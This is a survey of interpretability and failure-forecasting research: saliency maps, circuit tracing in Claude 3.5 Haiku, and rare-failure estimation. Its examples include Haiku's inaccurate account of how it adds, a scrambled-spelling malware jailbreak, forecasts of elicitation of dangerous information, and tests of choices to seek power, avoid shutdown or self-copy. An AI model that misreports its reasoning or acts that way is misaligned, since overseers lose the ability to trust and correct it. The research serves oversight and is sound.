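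In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, across 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

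They then tested three claims of this type on agents they had trained. Blurring or masking pixels produces screens the game would never show, so they used Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly.

The first claim came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often cut a tunnel through the wall and send the ball up behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and the claim is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it faded when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. The highlight was also lost when they mirrored the whole scene.

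The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, often because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

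The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it. In 1,000 frames of play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak, and its sign varied from enemy to enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies, no correlation was larger than 0.063.

These results count more against the explanations people drew from the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout agent may have responded differently to tunnels in different places, in which case the maps were accurate and people generalized too far from one of them. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the displayed score, which few people would have guessed. But it couldn't show how the agent used the score, or how much a given change would lower its performance. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining, though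 they tested only one kind of agent on two games.

### Predicting an agent's next action

Saliency maps could help people anticipate an agent's behavior. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of an agent trained with hints and one trained without them, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the agent trained without hints rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw saliency maps. However, the survey had no comparison group, and the students didn't have to predict the agents' actions.

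In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants, and the participants predicted which one. They then saw the agent's choice and, depending on their group, saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

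Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain or lose from an action. The agent learned a separate estimate $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly city, and chose the action $a$ with the highest total in the current state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

No type of explanation consistently improved predictions. On four decisions, at least 75% of people without any explanation were right, so there was little room for improvement. On the most counterintuitive ones, none of the four groups beat a random guess. On three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best, apparently because both explanations together were too much to take in. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so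 it could help only with later decisions, but Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved with practice.

The explanations helped more when Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent worked. Participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When everyone who saw each kind of explanation was compared with everyone who didn't, the evidence of an effect was weaker for saliency maps (p = 0.086) than for reward bars (p = 0.012). Eight people noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the risk of hitting its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. An explanation can evidently help someone find a fault in an agent without improving their forecasts of its next move.

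Written explanations have had more success. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation written by a language model, and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate than with no explanation or a template-based one, and about as accurate as with explanations by human experts. Participants read these explanations before their second prediction, so the comparison with Anderson and colleagues doesn't show that written explanations work better than heatmaps.

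### What some maps cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an important group of methods has a problem more basic than the faults of particular methods or users, which could explain the failures so far. They considered how a model would respond to a change in one feature, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise or lower the model's estimate of the risk of default.

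The running example, $\min(x, 1)$, equals 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. So do $x/2$ and the function that equals $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ after that. By completeness, integrated gradients therefore gives $x$ a score of 1 for all three. But at $x = 2$ the first function is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling, so nobody could tell from the score which way the output will move.

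The theorem extends this to models with many features under these assumptions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular version of the Shapley method, meet both conditions.
- **The baseline reaches outside the range in question.** The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values beyond the changes the user is asking about.
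- **The class of possible models is rich.** It must include models that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to distinguish near the input, and that are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the user correctly answers "rising", and specificity the same for falling models and "falling". Whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

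$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip is right 50% of the time about both rising and falling models, and no rule based on the scores can improve on that trade-off. If a user is right at least 90% of the time about every rising model, the same user is right at most 10% of the time about some falling models.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the proof's counterexamples. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked how well each method could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

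The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or the blur maps of Atari agents, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does reliably reveal whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change, and most attribution methods work on linear models. For larger changes to a complex model, they recommend simply running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, the probability of detecting it is at least

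$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Querying the model is the most direct kind of black-box forecast. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method can produce a full ranking of features that is both faithful and stable when features are correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features.

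### Tests since 2025

Researchers now test attribution on language models, where the map scores words instead of pixels. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method scored highest, removed the rest, and checked how much of the model's original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. An explanation "wins" if it preserves the prediction better than a random set does.

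In 18 of 56 English test configurations, explanations won less than half the time, though the win rate was above 40% in all but two of the 18. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which tended to favor function words at the start of a sentence. For one film review, the gradient method highlighted "a" and "movie", while attention weights highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive". Gradients also produced the highest win rate, 97.2%, for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of logical inference.

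The results depended heavily on the choice of test. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted tokens with words from other examples instead of deleting them, the win rate for attention on Llama 3.2 in the same logic test fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. This change altered the verdict in five of the 28 comparisons using attention. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another flaw in some tests, where a method can score higher just because it keeps more of the input. Many published faithfulness scores are therefore hard to compare.

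One response is to make explanations more like forecasts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal concepts. The changes must be of a kind that appeared in training, so that the strangeness of an input doesn't itself cause the effect. Gradients fail this definition because they describe the effects of tiny changes, not the large ones people want to know about. They can still help find candidates to test, and they have helped researchers recover rules planted in language models.

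*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps of game-playing agents as still mostly an exploratory tool, and proposes measuring how they change over training instead of inspecting a few by eye. One obstacle is that nobody knows the correct map for a trained agent. Maier and colleagues have started on this problem by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. They know exactly how the console works, so they can check a map of it against the truth. In Space Invaders, the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero, which would wrongly suggest that the joystick does nothing. The gradient was zero because the joystick moves the cannon in whole steps and the function is flat between steps, as $\min(x, 1)$ is beyond 1. A smoothed version of the gradient fell entirely on the cannon. They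 have not yet explained an agent playing on the console.

Saliency maps have a more practical use in robotics. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They masked parts of the image, measured how much the predicted action changed, and calculated the share of the total effect that came from things irrelevant to the task. This share predicted how well the models generalized. An overseer could use it as an early warning without interpreting the heatmap, provided someone can specify in advance which parts of the scene should be irrelevant.

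## Tracing a circuit inside a language model

A saliency map can show that a language model's answer depends on the word "Dallas", but not what the model does with that word. Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between the word and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

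In their introductory example, Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the whole answer during training. Nobody can tell which from the answer alone, because both methods produce the same answer.

### Building a readable substitute

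Haiku is a transformer, a network that alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Individual neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder to replace them. A transcoder has features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. It can therefore stand in for the layer's computation.

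In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

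JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ to shrink the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, with a penalty for using many features.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The researchers call the network with transcoder features in place of MLP neurons a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

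The substitute agrees with the original model half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference between the two, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original's output on that prompt because it was built to do so, so the match isn't evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

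### From features to a graph

The next step is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affected one another and the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The strength of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times the weight connecting them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

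The researchers hold fixed the attention patterns and the scaling that the network applies between layers, so these contributions add up to the target's total input. The problem of how to split the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ therefore doesn't arise inside the graph. But the graph can't explain anything the researchers hold fixed.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each one influences the output along paths of every length. Let $G$ be the matrix of edge strengths, ignoring signs and scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Then $G^2$ covers the two-step paths, $G^3$ the three-step paths, and so on, and the total influence is

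$$G + G^2 + G^3 + \cdots = (I - G)^{-1} - I$$

Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behavior by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers do the last step by hand. They label the features, then group those that do the same job on this prompt into "supernodes". For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, only the initial D mattered, so the researchers treated the three as one.

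### Swapping Texas for California

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

So far this is a hypothesis drawn from the replacement model. After settling on the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. To suppress a group, they set its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values.

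| Change to Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken, but "Texas" features hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

For the swap, the researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find Haiku's "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because the swap would not be expected to produce that answer if Haiku had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Changing only the city in the prompt would have given much weaker evidence, because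 a model could have memorized the answer for Oakland too.

The tests are fairly coarse because the researchers change whole groups of features at once. They also usually report results for the choice of layers that had the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and model is automatic, because the procedure prevents indirect effects before a certain layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's output. In a broader check of pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted and the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

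### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. However, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line's seven words.

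When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token. The features also influenced words in the middle of the line, such as the "like" that introduces the rabbit comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. For example, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

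Here the explanation yields a forecast, though not yet a reliable one, since anyone reading the features at the line break could narrow down the last word well in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features. The 70% figure measures how well they could control the ending, not how often the active features match the ending when nobody intervenes. A forecaster would also have to beat simpler methods. Many people could guess "rabbit" or "habit" from "grab it", and an overseer could have the model write the line ten times. But these methods wouldn't show that the model had picked a word before it started the line.

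### When the model's own account is wrong

Haiku's arithmetic shows why an overseer might want more than a model's own explanation of its answer. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is roughly 92. Another determines the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths. Haiku probably learned to describe addition from explanations people wrote, and learned to add separately.

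The explanation of this circuit correctly predicted that suppressing certain features would change the last digit of the answer but not the rough size of the sum. It didn't reliably predict the new digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have made it answer 92, as if both numbers ended in 6, but it answered 91.

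### Costs and blind spots

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. When a graph is readable, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, although testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly estimates a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph covers a single output token, so at two hours a graph, explaining every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours. Training the transcoder also requires substantial resources, but researchers do it only once per model.

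One reason the method fails on the other prompts is that error terms affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so researchers can't trace them back any further. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku to write malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This is a serious problem for oversight, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange inputs.

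Another reason is that the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. The researchers asked Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that comes after "(b)", but didn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct. That step depended on where the model directed its attention. Through further work by hand, the researchers found features that respond to correct options, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

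Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which can matter a great deal. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with these tools could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

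### Many circuits for one behavior

Even if a circuit reproduces a behavior perfectly and passes every intervention, other circuits may explain the behavior just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this the identifiability problem, after the question in statistics of whether data can single out one set of parameters.

They studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

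Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in total. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even perfect intervention results couldn't show which algorithm the network used.

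As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks, and the problem may be milder in language models, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

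Ameisen and colleagues built two graphs of an 18-layer model's computation on a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, one with a cross-layer transcoder and one with a separate transcoder for each layer. The graph from the separate transcoders included a chain of seven steps through "Copenhagen" features, and it showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph reduced the chain to features in the first layer and did not show the mutual reinforcement. If that reinforcement takes place in the real model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

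Someone who only wants to predict or control a model might not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable, and it works as long as the explanations lead to the same predictions. It is riskier if an overseer plans to fix the model by editing one of the circuits, or if the explanations lead to different predictions for untested inputs.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

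*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with a translation model. English doesn't mark the gender of "the doctor", but Spanish does, so the model has to choose one. Suppose a neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and in the data used to study that neuron, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could then represent "doctor", which would suggest that the model is biased, or "male", which would not. More examples of the same kind would fit both descriptions, so the researchers would need sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs.

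Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a safety feature for "refusal", identified from a model's activations on chats, did not generalize to ordinary web text. Transcoders carry the same risk. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder that reproduced a model perfectly on its training data might have learned a different function, and so go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

A graph for one prompt may not apply even to similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits found for a single prompt from those found for a whole task by averaging each component's importance over many examples. They recommend rewording the prompt and changing the random seed to check whether findings still hold. They also complain that researchers often publish carefully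 chosen examples without saying how often their method failed.

Some mechanisms found on one prompt also operate on others. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Haiku was apparently adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. An explanation drawn from a simple sum correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a very different text, which is much better evidence than another test on the original sum.

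Researchers usually don't know whether a circuit found in one model also appears in others. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most circuit analysis covers one model, often at a single point in its training. They cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found consistent high-level mechanisms across model sizes and stages of training. But a company that updates its model would still have to check that an old explanation holds.

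### Automating the work

In May 2025, Anthropic released its tools for use on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Other researchers have since automated much of the manual grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from text that activates it, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost between about $0.05 and $0.60 per graph. They ran an automated test of whether a group's description identified the text that activated it. Their groups scored 82–84%, about as well as the human ones at 82%, where chance is 50%.

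They tried the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using the small model Gemma-2-2B. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that supernode made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. This is impressive, although automating a search is easier when researchers already know what the missing step should be.

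Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would have taken people 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and had GPT-5.4 pick 10 for human review. Two were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma was about to write "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

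Descriptions written by a language model can be wrong, so some newer methods rely more on what features do. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by which input tokens activate them and which outputs they promote. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses Birardi and Paulo's procedure, which gives the model short test prompts about particular concepts and groups the features that respond similarly.

Researchers are also trying to make the models themselves easier to trace. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model so that each part of its attention layers draws on only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, and the attribution graphs had fewer components to follow. Gao and colleagues trained models with almost all their weights set to zero, in some cases more than 99%. These models have much smaller circuits, but they perform worse for their size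 and take much more compute to train. They are also hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model.

Automation has so far done more to reduce the work of reading a graph than to improve what the graph contains. Patel and colleagues' method ignores where in the prompt a feature is active and how features influence one another, and its labels were too coarse to recover the known structure of arithmetic circuits. People also find those features hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they worked only from examples of text, and once took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete list of inputs exists for a feature related to refusing requests.

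## Estimating the chance of a failure too rare to appear in testing

An overseer who can't list the inputs that trigger a failure can still try to estimate how often it will happen. Counting failures in tests works only if they are fairly common. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the chance of this result was 99.9%, yet a billion uses would still produce about 1,000 failures. With 95% confidence, the test rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would produce three million failures in a billion uses.

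### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, $p$, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behavior. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a query that gets a refusal in one test might get a harmful answer once in 500 attempts. Two queries can both pass a test even though one has a $p$ of 1% and the other a $p$ of one in a billion. The method forecasts failures from the highest values of $p$ among the test queries.

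They convert each probability into a score using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and can take any value from minus infinity to infinity. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight in the tail. The reason for expecting a Gumbel distribution here is a loose analogy with how training loss falls over time, so the straight line needs checking against data. The method fits $a$ and $b$ by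 ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test.

To extrapolate, let $Q$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The share above $Q$ is then $1/n$, so

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\log n = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so $Q$ rises with $n$. Inverting the score gives the forecast probability, $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$. The paper's formula has $\log n - b$ instead of $\log n + b$, apparently a typo.

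A simplified example uses two points instead of ten to draw the line. In this example, the worst 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 1%.

| Worst query in | Score $\psi$ | $-\log p$ | $p$ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

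Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.405 to the score, which multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 13%, whereas the printed formula would give 99%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to get the information out of four Claude models, two of them base models. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. They call this baseline the log-normal method because it makes $-\log p$ log-normal.

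Forecasts from the top ten scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or about 250, for the baseline. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer therefore can't treat a single forecast as accurate to within a factor of ten.

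Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The top-ten method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the top-ten method tends to overestimate the risk. The overestimates also grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

The same line can answer other questions about a deployment. One is how many queries will have an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. Here the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. Another is the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries runs once:

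$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to fail. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. Harmful answers can take many forms, so in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled each query 100 to 500 times and counted the answers that contained a key piece of information. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but this much sampling takes a lot of compute.

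The researchers also studied behavior that no user was trying to provoke. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no system prompt in the test made this misaligned option the more likely choice, forecasts of how many prompts would do so in deployment were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what an agent would do on a real server.

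The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. Developers can narrow the gap between test and deployment queries by drawing their tests from real usage, as OpenAI does when it replays user conversations in its simulated deployments. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would take about a billion queries.

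### Importance sampling

A developer could instead search for failures directly, but finding one doesn't show how likely it is, because a search can turn up failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares a standard statistical correction for this problem with a method that doesn't need to find any failures.

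Their problem is narrower than Jones and colleagues'. The model always outputs its top-ranked token, so all the randomness is in the input $x$, which comes from a known distribution $p(x)$ such as random English words or random Python code. They estimate how often the output is a particular token $t$. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the target token and give an estimate of zero.

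Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, $q(x)$, that makes the rare output more common, then gives each example a lower weight to compensate:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the output is $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model produces $t$ exactly when the prompt ends in "xylophone", and one prompt in a million does. If half the prompts in $q$ end that way, half the samples produce $t$, and each of those has weight $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. The average over all samples is $10^{-6}$, the correct probability.

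The hard part is finding a good $q$ without knowing about xylophones. Wu and Hilton used gradients, as a saliency map does, to see which input tokens pushed the model toward the target output. Their simpler method samples those tokens more often, choosing each position independently. The other method takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. It adapts a known algorithm for finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Both are white-box methods because computing gradients requires access to the weights, but neither can give an estimate above zero unless it finds an input that produces the target output.

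### Extrapolating from activations

The alternative is to infer the probability from how the model's activations vary on ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has four steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the output layer.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, $a$ and $b$. Part $a$ lies along a single direction that leads toward the target token, and $b$ is everything else. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated.
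3. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs. This gives $n^2$ synthetic activations.
4. Calculate what share of the synthetic activations would make the model output the target token.

65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations of $a$ and $b$, enough to detect probabilities of one in a billion. Suppose the target token requires an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each occurring in one input in 10,000. The sample probably contains several of each but no input with both, and QLD would still estimate the probability at about one in 100 million. That estimate is right only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the same inputs tend to produce both, the true probability could be far higher.

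To score the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so an error of a given factor counts equally however rare the token is. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

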